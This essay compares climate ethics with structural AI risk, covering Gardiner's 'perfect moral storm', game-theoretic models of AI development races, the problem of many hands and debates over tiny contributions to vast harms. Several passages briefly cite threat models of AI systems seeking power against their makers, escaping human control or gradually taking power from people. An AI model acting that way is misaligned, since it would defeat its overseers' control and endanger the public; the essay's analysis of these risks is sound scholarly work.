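# Climate Change Ethics as a Model for Responsibility for Structural AI Risk

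## What is structural AI risk, and why is it compared with climate change?

Structural AI risk is risk that arises because artificial intelligence changes the incentives and environment in which people act, or because those incentives shape how people build and use AI. It can arise even when nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. For example, two rival companies may each cut their safety tests short because they fear losing to the other, or two nuclear powers may grow nervous because new software makes hidden missiles easier to find. Everyone involved may act sensibly from their own point of view, yet the outcome may still be terrible and it may be hard to say whose fault it was.

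Climate change poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Billions of people burn fuel to heat their homes and get to work, and hardly any of them want a hotter planet. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about who should be held responsible for the warming and who should pay to limit it. Some writers on AI now draw on this field, known as climate ethics. Its usefulness to them depends on how similar the two problems are.

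### Accident, misuse and structure

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, for instance to fake a politician's voice, and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, even though the causes often begin much earlier. This focus, they argued, leads people to remedies aimed at that last step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on access, and punishment for culprits.

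Their illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. In 1914 the European powers relied on railways to mobilise their armies, and because the schedules interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but they narrowed leaders' choices even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

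One of two questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about AI is how it affects structure, meaning the environment and incentives that people face. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike and could hit back. If AI helps a rival track submarines and missiles that used to be safe, the state can no longer count on those weapons surviving, and in a crisis it has a reason to escalate first, even if its aims are purely defensive. The war that followed might not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They suspect similar mechanisms in cyber operations, where AI may favour attackers, and in markets, where it may favour the largest firms.

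The other question is how existing structures affect AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better software alone would not have removed the pressure on the engineers.

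The Uber case also shows that structural risk overlaps with other kinds of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. The post classes the crash as partly an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers had decided to put looking good above safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that they had no choice. The objection is a good one, because pressure from competitors explains the engineers' decision but does not settle whether they are to blame.

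### The assumption that one agent changes nothing

People who study misuse or accidents look for an agent whose better conduct would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view starts from the premise that in many situations "the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set the snow moving.

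The assumption is that the level of risk would stay about the same if any one agent alone behaved differently, even though it would fall steeply if many agents changed together. This parallels the familiar claim that one person's emissions make no difference to the climate. Some philosophers go from that claim to the inefficacy argument, which holds that an act is not wrong if the harm would be just as bad without it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not draw that moral conclusion, but they list climate change with segregation and war among the bad outcomes that come about "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them to".

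*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Dafoe, still makes this assumption. The paper sets out how Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, plans to make very capable AI safe. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. It excludes these risks from its scope because they often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address.

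This definition mentions one person and one system but not one company, so a harm could count as structural even if a single company could have prevented it by changing its conduct as a whole. The paper's overview describes structural risks differently, as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". That description is about moral fault, whereas the definition is about whether one agent could have changed the outcome, which is a causal question. Much of climate ethics is a dispute over whether the answer to the causal question settles the moral one.

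### Collective harm, many hands and two senses of responsibility

Collective harm is harm that many acts produce together, though no single act seems to cause it. For example, when many people take a short cut across a lawn, each bends only a few blades of grass, but together they wear a bare track. In *Collective responsibility for climate change*, a review of the philosophical debate, Hormio (2023) treats climate change as a possible example of collective harm and notes that philosophers disagree about whether a single emission makes a difference.

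*Being implicated*, a philosophical article on guilt and indignation, describes a man pinned to the floor of his house by a fallen beam. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him and walk on. Lifting the beam would have taken two people, so none of the three could have saved him while the others walked past. Likewise, even if only a few people contribute to a harm from AI, it does not follow that each of them could have made the difference.

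The problem of many hands concerns responsibility, while collective harm concerns causes. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define it as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. Suppose a school trip leaves a child behind at a museum. One teacher had counted the children before lunch, another assumed that the count still held, and the driver left when a helper waved. The school has failed the child, but each adult has a reasonable excuse. The phrase comes from government, where, as Thompson (1980) observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, so many officials contribute to decisions in such different ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The article nevertheless defends personal responsibility, judged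 by what each official caused and willed, against the habit of blaming either the person at the top or the organisation as a whole.

The word "responsibility" has two senses. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for harm already done. Someone who spills coffee on the office kitchen floor ought to mop it up; Hormio takes this principle of cleaning up one's own mess from the philosopher Henry Shue. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to help prevent or repair a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. A colleague who sees the puddle and has a mop within reach ought to do something before somebody slips, because she is able to help. The same person can have both kinds of responsibility, and in climate politics the same countries often do, but the reasons for them differ and so do the excuses. People may say "It would have happened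 without me" to try to escape blame, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to help.

### Who has made the comparison, and why

Writers have compared AI risk with climate change for different purposes. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) wanted to reform European law to address what she calls societal harm, meaning damage to interests that a whole society shares, such as equality, democracy and the rule of law. She distinguishes this from "collective harm", the sum of the harms that members of a group suffer. Societal harm usually comes from a practice that many organisations repeat rather than from one use of one system, so it can be spread too thinly for anyone to feel responsible. It may also take years to show. Each victim may lose too little to justify the cost of going to court, which Smuha calls the threshold problem.

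Lawmakers had faced this difficulty before with pollution. European environmental law provides for impact assessments before a project begins, an independent agency that monitors the environment, and rights to obtain information and go to court without proving personal injury. Smuha proposed equivalents for AI. She also criticised the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for judging the risk of each system in isolation and ignoring the cumulative effect of its widespread use.

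Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the comparison more narrowly, to help explain why anyone would release an AI system that might seek power against its makers' intentions, given that nobody wants that result. Part of his answer is that the decision involves an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Emitters do not pay the full social cost of carbon, and a company that releases a risky system for profit would not bear all the harm from a disaster. He offers the analogy tentatively ("Climate change might be some analogy") and adds that many competitive industries, including pharmaceuticals, have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up.

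In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written for campaigners, Newman (2023) argues that the climate movement succeeded, to the extent that it has, by building organisations and political relationships over decades, and that people worried about AI should do the same. The essay's list of differences between the two problems is more useful here. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's machinery at a cost of trillions of dollars, while Newman expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount by comparison. However, clean energy can now beat dirty energy on price, whereas safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI.

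By 2024 the comparison had reached the debate about human extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe through an accumulation of smaller disruptions that wear society down until a further shock causes collapse. She calls this "structurally akin to the incremental rise in greenhouse gases". Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), reviewed 86 papers on large-scale risks from AI and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate. They set out to record what scholars say without judging whether it is plausible, so their review is evidence only of how common this view has become.

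### The questions on which the comparison turns

Whether the arguments of climate ethics apply to AI depends partly on how many people contribute to the risk. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts nuclear weapons, which are controlled by "a handful of powerful actors", with climate change, which results from the combined small effects of everybody's choices. AI resembles both, because a few companies build the most capable systems and many people and firms use them.

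How the contributions combine also matters. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, and more of them means more warming. Newman thinks most AI risks also grow incrementally, through a little more spam or a few more lost jobs, except for the risk that AI could pass a point where it escapes human control. Nobody knows where that point lies. When harm grows incrementally, each contributor adds a share, but when it comes at a threshold, most contributions may cause no harm and one may cause nearly all of it. Carlsmith describes another possibility, in which each release of a system carries a small risk and the risks accumulate over time and across many companies. In a hypothetical case with a hundred independent releases, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

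Another difference is that scientists can measure global temperature, while Newman points out that nothing comparable exists for the risk from AI. Smuha similarly concedes that, in her own analogy, a weakened rule of law is not visible in the way an oil leak is. She suggests breaking interests such as the rule of law down into parts that can be scored, as existing rule-of-law indices do. That would help to track the damage, but it would not show which company or system had caused it.

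Carlsmith himself sees an important difference between climate change and AI risk in who bears the harm, which affects people's motives to prevent it. Climate change generally harms emitters themselves only slightly and after a delay. Much of the burden falls on later generations who have no say, which is one part of what the philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls a "perfect moral storm". The worst kind of AI disaster could quickly harm the people who released the system, which should make them more careful than emitters are. Carlsmith doubts that this will always be enough, since any single release may add little to the danger and people have often risked their lives for power, glory or discovery.

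*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated how responsible various actors are for addressing each of a range of AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated highest. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received high ratings, with a median of 4 to 5 out of 5 for most kinds of risk, while users were rated at most moderately responsible. These results are in some tension with the view of Shah and colleagues that structural risks are especially hard for a developer to address, although the survey covered many kinds of AI risk, not only structural ones. Its definition of responsibility also combined an actor's obligation to lead, its capability and its causal influence on the harm, so an expert who thinks developers are to blame and one who merely thinks they are best placed to help could have given the same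 score.

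## What is Gardiner's "perfect moral storm", and how much of it applies to AI?

Much of climate ethics is about who owes what to whom. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, asks why people would find it hard to act on climate change even if they knew the answer. He takes his image from Sebastian Junger's book about the Andrea Gail, a fishing boat that met three bad storms at once. He defines a perfect storm as an unusual convergence of factors that are harmful separately and likely to be disastrous together. In climate change, the three storms are global, intergenerational and theoretical. He argues that together they make people very vulnerable to moral corruption, meaning distorted thinking and talk about a problem that lets them avoid what it morally requires of them.

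### The global storm

Gardiner identifies three characteristics of climate change and first considers how they appear across space. Causes and effects are dispersed, since a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Ohio warms Kenya as much as a tonne emitted in Nairobi. Agency is fragmented, because a vast number of people and institutions cause warming and no common structure unites them into one agent that could decide to stop. Institutions are inadequate, because no effective global authority can make countries limit their emissions.

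Analysts usually describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Gardiner states it as two conditions on agents who are deciding whether to pollute:

- PD1: cooperation is collectively rational. Each agent prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which nobody does.
- PD2: restricting one's own pollution is individually irrational. Each agent prefers not to do it, whatever the others do.

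Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to cut emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and brings a milder climate worth 2 units to each country.

| | B cuts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | A 1, B 1 | A −1, B 2 |
| A pollutes | A 2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

PD1 holds because each country gets 1 if both cut and 0 if neither does. PD2 holds because A gains 1 unit by polluting, whatever B does. A gets 2 instead of 1 if B cuts, and 0 instead of −1 if B pollutes. B reasons the same way, so both pollute and get 0.

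The standard remedy is what the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". If the two countries agree on a fine of 2 units for polluting, cutting pollution becomes the better choice for each, whatever the other country does. Gardiner finds this analysis partly encouraging, because countries also deal with one another over trade and security, and parties with such wider dealings often solve problems of this kind. However, no existing global body could reliably collect the fine.

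Other features of climate change make agreement even harder. Scientists cannot say precisely how warming will affect each country, so some governments may wonder whether they would gain from it, in which case PD1 would fail for them. Fossil fuels support whole economies, which gives powerful people a reason to resist change. Richer countries have emitted the most, while poorer countries face the worst effects and are badly placed to hold the richer ones to account.

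### The intergenerational storm

Gardiner thinks the same characteristics are more serious across time. He cites an estimate that 17 to 33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air in a thousand years. The warming people feel today comes mainly from past emissions, so by the time they see bad effects, they have already made worse ones unavoidable. The full harm from today's emissions will come long after the politicians who allowed them have left office. Generations that never coexist also cannot unite and act as one agent, as countries could in principle.

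The prisoner's dilemma between countries assumes that each government represents its citizens "in perpetuity". Gardiner instead supposes that governments favour people alive now, which creates a problem between generations. In the pure form of this problem, where generations do not overlap, almost every generation would prefer that all of them restrict pollution, but each does better by polluting when its turn comes.

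For example, suppose that a generation loses 3 units by limiting its pollution and spares each later generation 4 units of harm. If three successive generations do this, the first loses 3 units, the second has a net gain of 1 and the third has a net gain of 5. The first generation therefore has no selfish reason to limit its pollution. If it pollutes freely, the second faces the same choice without having received any benefit. Even if the first showed restraint, the second would still save 3 units by polluting, because nobody can take back the benefit it has already received.

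Gardiner considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma because the usual remedies are unavailable. Countries can punish one another or return favours, but future people can do neither to a generation that is already dead. Delay also makes the problem worse. Emissions were growing at about 2% a year when he wrote, which adds 22% in a decade, and new power stations and roads make later cuts more expensive. A generation that inherits a dangerous climate may have to burn more fuel to protect itself, harming the generation after it.

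### The theoretical storm and moral corruption

The theoretical storm is the least developed part of Gardiner's case and takes up only a paragraph of the paper. Gardiner says that even the best moral theories struggle with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, nonhuman animals, nature, and "contingent persons", meaning people whose existence depends on what others choose now. Climate change raises all these difficulties at once, but he doesn't show how any particular theory fails.

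Gardiner then names eight forms of moral corruption, of which he discusses only selective attention: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. Politicians dwell on uncertainty and cost, which seem to excuse delay, and neglect the scientific consensus and the claims of later generations. Gardiner suspects that scholars may do something similar. The model that treats climate change as a dilemma between nations may be popular partly because it suits people now alive, since it assumes that they have no conflict with their descendants. Governments can then sign a weak agreement and call it a triumph, without admitting even to themselves that they are exploiting future generations.

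### Does a stag hunt fit climate change better?

The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler object that Gardiner relies too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma and neglects the stag hunt. In this game, each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes everyone. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 1, and somebody who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter should then do whatever they expect the others to do. Everyone hunting the stag is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by switching alone, and so is everyone chasing hares. PD1 holds in this game, but PD2 does not, because nobody gains by deserting a hunt that the others have joined. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore distrust.

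Replying to Smead and Sandler in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2013) reports that they think countries may be "stuck" with the hare in this way. They also recommend using several games to describe different aspects of climate change. Gardiner agrees that different games can fit different aspects, but points out that a single aspect cannot be both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

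His main reply depends on what counts as a country's interest. If governments favour their present citizens, a weak climate agreement may already be the stag, the outcome they most want, and better coordination would not produce a stronger agreement. If they gave future citizens full weight, a stag hunt would become more plausible. But such governments might fear catastrophe so much that they would cut emissions whatever others did, and the situation would then no longer be a stag hunt. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that countries already want strong climate policy. It is a weaker reply to the more modest claim that distrust is an extra obstacle among countries that do want it.

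Ortmann and Veit continue the dispute over models in *Theory Roulette*. They complain that writers have modelled climate change as a tragedy of the commons (a prisoner's dilemma over a shared resource) so often that it has become a standard example. They look for a principled way to choose between competing models, because choosing the wrong one means gambling with existential risk.

### Do AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma?

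If AI developers and states face a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down fails without penalties, but if they face a stag hunt, trust can be enough to sustain it, provided that each side has good enough evidence of what the other is doing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning of people who want their country to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In this reasoning, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, so PD1 and PD2 both hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the numbers, though they say only the order matters. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. They lower the value of racing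 alone from 4 to 3, because rivals could steal or sabotage the leading system and the winner might never dominate them.

In their revised table, racing still never leaves a country worse off than holding back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy therefore depends less on the table than on their separate claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

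*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and describes the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, as a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspection could then be good enough even if it were far from perfect. But the numbers are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

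PD1 can fail as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Each developer prefers to be unsafe whatever the other does, but both also prefer being unsafe together to being safe together, which game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a social dilemma only when the players count the risk of losing everything by the end. Over the whole race, mutual safety is worth 59 to each player and mutual unsafe development is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss, so mutual safety is better only if the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%.

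| Situation | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | PD1 | PD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate example above | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| The case for racing to AGI | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Experimental game, one round | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.6 | No | Yes |

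Deadlock matters because PD1 concerns what the players want, which may differ from what is good for everyone else. Two companies that think disaster is unlikely may prefer an outcome where both race and both get rich. The conflict is then between them and the public, so helping them trust each other would not slow them down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how a single race could change from one kind of game to another. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a constant rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely as the gap widens. If the technology is not very dangerous, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, much as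 in a stag hunt. If the danger is high enough, only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

So PD1 probably holds for developers and states that take the danger seriously, but PD2 is much less certain than in the standard account of climate change. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies endorsed slowing down. This does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

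The rest of the global storm applies unevenly. Agency is less fragmented in AI, since a few companies build the most capable systems. AI has no world authority either, but the American companies share a government that could fine them all, while no government has authority over the countries negotiating emissions. Cooperation between states depends heavily on what each can observe. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that rivals could see. But rivals can't tell from the sight of a data centre how capable its models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide recent progress, because a firm that breaks the pact can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

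### What a lasting lead would change

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, argues that climate change, unlike AI, gets easier to solve with time. As climate damage mounts, countries gain less from polluting, until they prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But the first to build AGI might secure its position permanently. The loser would then have no later chance to retaliate, and the temptation to race alone would never shrink.

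The essay is more hopeful about climate change than Gardiner is. It assumes that polluting countries will stay in the game long enough to suffer the damage and will care about it. If each generation passes the damage on to the next, the game may never improve for the people making the decision. Temptation may therefore persist with both climate change and AI, although the remedies differ. The essay also concedes that the expected benefit of AGI may not be real, since a developer that rushes may lose control of what it builds. If developers came to believe this, their dilemma too would begin to turn into a stag hunt.

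Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this trade-off into a model of two states. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They vary the winner's advantage, the gap between the two states, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Four situations result:

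- Safe harmony: the cost of catastrophe is so high that both states pause.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this.
- Trust: both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

A larger winner's advantage makes racing more likely, and the temptation is greatest when the states are nearly level. Subversion has no counterpart in Gardiner's dilemma, where every party faces the same incentives. The possibility of subversion suggests that a leader's restraint might not be enough, even if the leader has its own good reasons for restraint.

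*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that all states prefer coordinated restraint, since nobody knows who will win and a hasty winner faces the same danger as everyone else. But a state that is confident of winning and thinks the danger is small may reasonably prefer to race. A lasting lead therefore makes PD2 apply again, but only to states that expect both to win and to stay in control.

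Fear of a rival can also lead a state to race even if it has no wish to dominate. *The Manhattan Trap* imagines that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control will go ahead. That decision depends heavily on the 20% estimate, which may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative of an ASI race" and warns that the United States could goad China into a contest.

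### When the harm would come, and who would bear it

The intergenerational storm fits sudden AI disasters poorly. Carlsmith observes that such a disaster could soon reach the people who caused it, and his point is stronger if the companies' forecasts are roughly right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put human-level AI "probably three to five years away". On that timescale, the developers, their rivals and most of their potential victims are alive at the same time, so they can vote, sue, regulate and bargain, which Gardiner's separate generations cannot do.

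A pause would also work faster than a halt to emissions. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after people stop emitting it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger falls during a pause as safety research catches up, and eventually reaches zero. That is a simplification, and it holds only before a disaster, because people who lost control of a powerful system might never regain it.

Slower risks look more like climate change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of catastrophic risks includes an accumulation of disruptions that ends in collapse, which they take from Kasirzadeh, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as competition pushes people to rely on them. A company that automates a department saves money this year, while any loss of human control would come later and fall mostly on others, some of whom may not have been born yet. But the delay may be shorter than the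 centuries over which carbon dioxide acts. A company that cares only about the next few years is also easier to hold responsible than a past generation, because courts and regulators can make it pay for later harm while it still exists.

The distribution of harm differs too. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over superintelligence as a public harm that threatens both the developer and its rival, whereas the countries that emitted most are generally not the most vulnerable to warming. But an AI catastrophe could also kill people in countries that have no frontier developer and no say in the decision, much like the poorer countries in Gardiner's global storm.

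### Moral theory and moral corruption in the case of AI

Moral theory is no better developed for AI than for climate change. Both raise unsettled questions about contingent persons, such as whether human extinction would wrong the people who would otherwise have lived. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

Whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma may also depend on how bad extinction is compared with subjection to a rival, which is a moral judgement that game theory cannot supply. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. *The Manhattan Trap* imagines an American government that counts subjection to a rival as equal to extinction. The model by Roussel and colleagues allows extinction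 to be far worse, which can turn a race into a pause.

This part of the storm applies to AI but gives developers little excuse. Most moral theories condemn exposing living people to a substantial risk of death without their consent, whatever they imply about future generations. So someone can oppose a reckless AI release without first settling the ethics of extinction.

Gardiner's account of moral corruption carries over to AI more fully. The story of an unavoidable race is convenient for anyone who wants to continue, because if PD2 holds, restraint by one developer achieves nothing. OpenAI has argued that restricting its use of copyrighted material would weaken America in the race with China. Selective attention here means focusing on what a rival might do with AGI and overlooking the chance that the winner loses control of it. Spreading the story can also help make it true, since in a stag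 hunt both hunters will desert if each is persuaded that the other will.

A convenient belief may still be correct, and support for slowing AI development can be convenient too. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of proposals to slow development warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Suspicion of motives is a reason to examine the claimed payoffs more closely, but it cannot establish what the payoffs are.

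### Kaas's "perfect technological storm"

Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, applies the image directly to AI, but to a different problem. He is concerned with machines presented as replacements for human judgement, although in his view they can only calculate and lack the ethical commitments that judgement requires. People cannot see how these machines reach their results, they trust the machines too much (automation bias), and it is hard to say who is responsible for what the machines do. Together these problems encourage what Kaas calls moral complacency, in which people give up responsibility for decisions made with AI.

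A single hospital with a single diagnostic program could face all three problems, even without competitors, scattered causes or future generations. Its doctors may not understand the program's advice, may follow it anyway, and may then be unable to say whose mistake it was when a patient dies. Gardiner's storms arise from relations between many agents, whereas Kaas's arises mainly from the relation between people and a machine. Complacency is also on Gardiner's list, but there it is one way people avoid the demands of a problem from which they benefit, while Kaas's doctors may gain nothing from their complacency.

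Kaas's argument is therefore not evidence that AI has the same structure as climate change, even though he defines a storm almost as Gardiner does. It becomes relevant to structural risk when competition makes overtrust hard to avoid. If rival hospitals cut costs by letting the program decide, a hospital whose doctors still check every case may struggle to stay open.

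## Is it wrong to add a tiny amount to a vast harm?

Gardiner explains why people together do too little about climate change. A separate question is whether any one person does wrong by adding to it. Philosophers have argued about this since 2005, often using the example of a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. If the drive makes no difference to how bad climate change will be, it is hard to see who could complain about it. But if no driver does anything wrong, it is hard to explain how a billion drivers together could do so much harm.

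### The case for the Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, concludes that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. He accepts that climate change is serious and thinks governments, especially that of the United States, have a duty to limit it. He also grants that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel ashamed, and that it would be morally better to leave the car at home, but he claims that driving it violates no obligation.

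The obvious principle is that people must not cause harm to others. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that a Sunday drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harms of climate change, which would happen without it and would not happen if nobody else burned fuel. He admits that an act can cause harm without being either. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with somebody inside, when three would be enough. He thinks a sixth person who joins in causes harm, because that person intends the death and is doing something unusual. Similarly, people say that a struck match caused a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen, because oxygen is always there and struck matches are not. The Sunday driver intends no harm and does what millions of others do, so Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the drive does not cause harm. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already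 in flood.

Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, give a good reason to doubt that intention and unusualness determine whether someone causes climate change. They imagine Arthur, who hates humanity and runs a large petrol engine in his backyard for an hour every Sunday to damage the environment. His act is intentional and unusual, yet it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change while a driver who emits the same amount does not.

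Sinnott-Armstrong also argues that even if the drive warms the planet by an infinitesimal amount, nobody can trace a storm or a drought to it, and only such events, not the warming itself, hurt people. Sandberg (2011) defends much the same conclusion in *My Emissions Make No Difference* but thinks this step needs more argument, since raising the risk of a flood might itself count as a harm. A drive could also affect a storm without anyone being able to trace the connection.

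Sinnott-Armstrong then considers other principles that might condemn the drive:

| Principle | His reply |
|---|---|
| Do not make a problem worse. | Climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and one drive does not increase their number. |
| Do not set a bad example. | The problem is too big for one driver to cause, even with the help of everyone who copies the driver. |
| Do not act in a way that expresses a vice. | It is hard to see the vice in fun that harms nobody. |
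| Do not do what ought to be illegal. | Someone who thinks petrol taxes should be higher need not send the government a cheque now. |
| Do not join a group whose acts together cause harm. | If an airport is so noisy that people miss their flights, one more loud conversation is not wrong, because they would miss them anyway. |
| Do not do what would be worse if everyone did it. | It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but any one person may decide not to. |

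The replies about making things worse and about vice depend on the assumption that the drive harms nobody, so they fail if it does harm someone.

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals should put pressure on governments. If a government neglects an unsafe bridge, he argues, a citizen has a duty to get the government to repair it, but no duty to fill in one of the cracks, even if the bridge would be safe once everyone had filled in one. He therefore thinks it better to enjoy the Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against such drives than to give up driving and do nothing else.

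Teaching notes on *It's Not My Fault* raise the worry that this argument also excuses political inaction. One letter to a politician is very unlikely to change climate policy. If a small chance of success is a reason to write the letter, a small chance of doing harm should be a reason not to drive. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer, perhaps rightly, that campaigning has better odds, but he would then be comparing two small effects and could no longer treat the effect of driving as nothing.

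### Parfit and the harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who dismiss tiny contributions make "mistakes in moral mathematics". He imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that gives every victim a thousandth of a painful electric current. All the victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit held that each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had inflicted severe pain on one person, because a thousandth of that pain for each of a thousand victims adds up to the same amount. Sandberg applies this reasoning to the climate, so that if a billion drivers together ruin two billion lives, each driver does the equivalent of ruining two lives.

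Critics object that a harm nobody can feel may not be a harm. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, considers an imperceptible increase in pain a contradiction in terms. He concludes that no single torturer harms anyone, although the torturers together do great harm. Parfit himself conceded that it may be better to appeal to what groups do together, because fewer people dispute that.

The objection is less troubling for climate change than for torture. Cullity (2019) points out in *Climate harms* that many of the harms are deaths, and a death either happens or does not. It cannot be spread over billions of drives so thinly that nobody notices. So if emissions cause deaths, some additions to the atmosphere must determine whether someone lives or dies, even if most do not.

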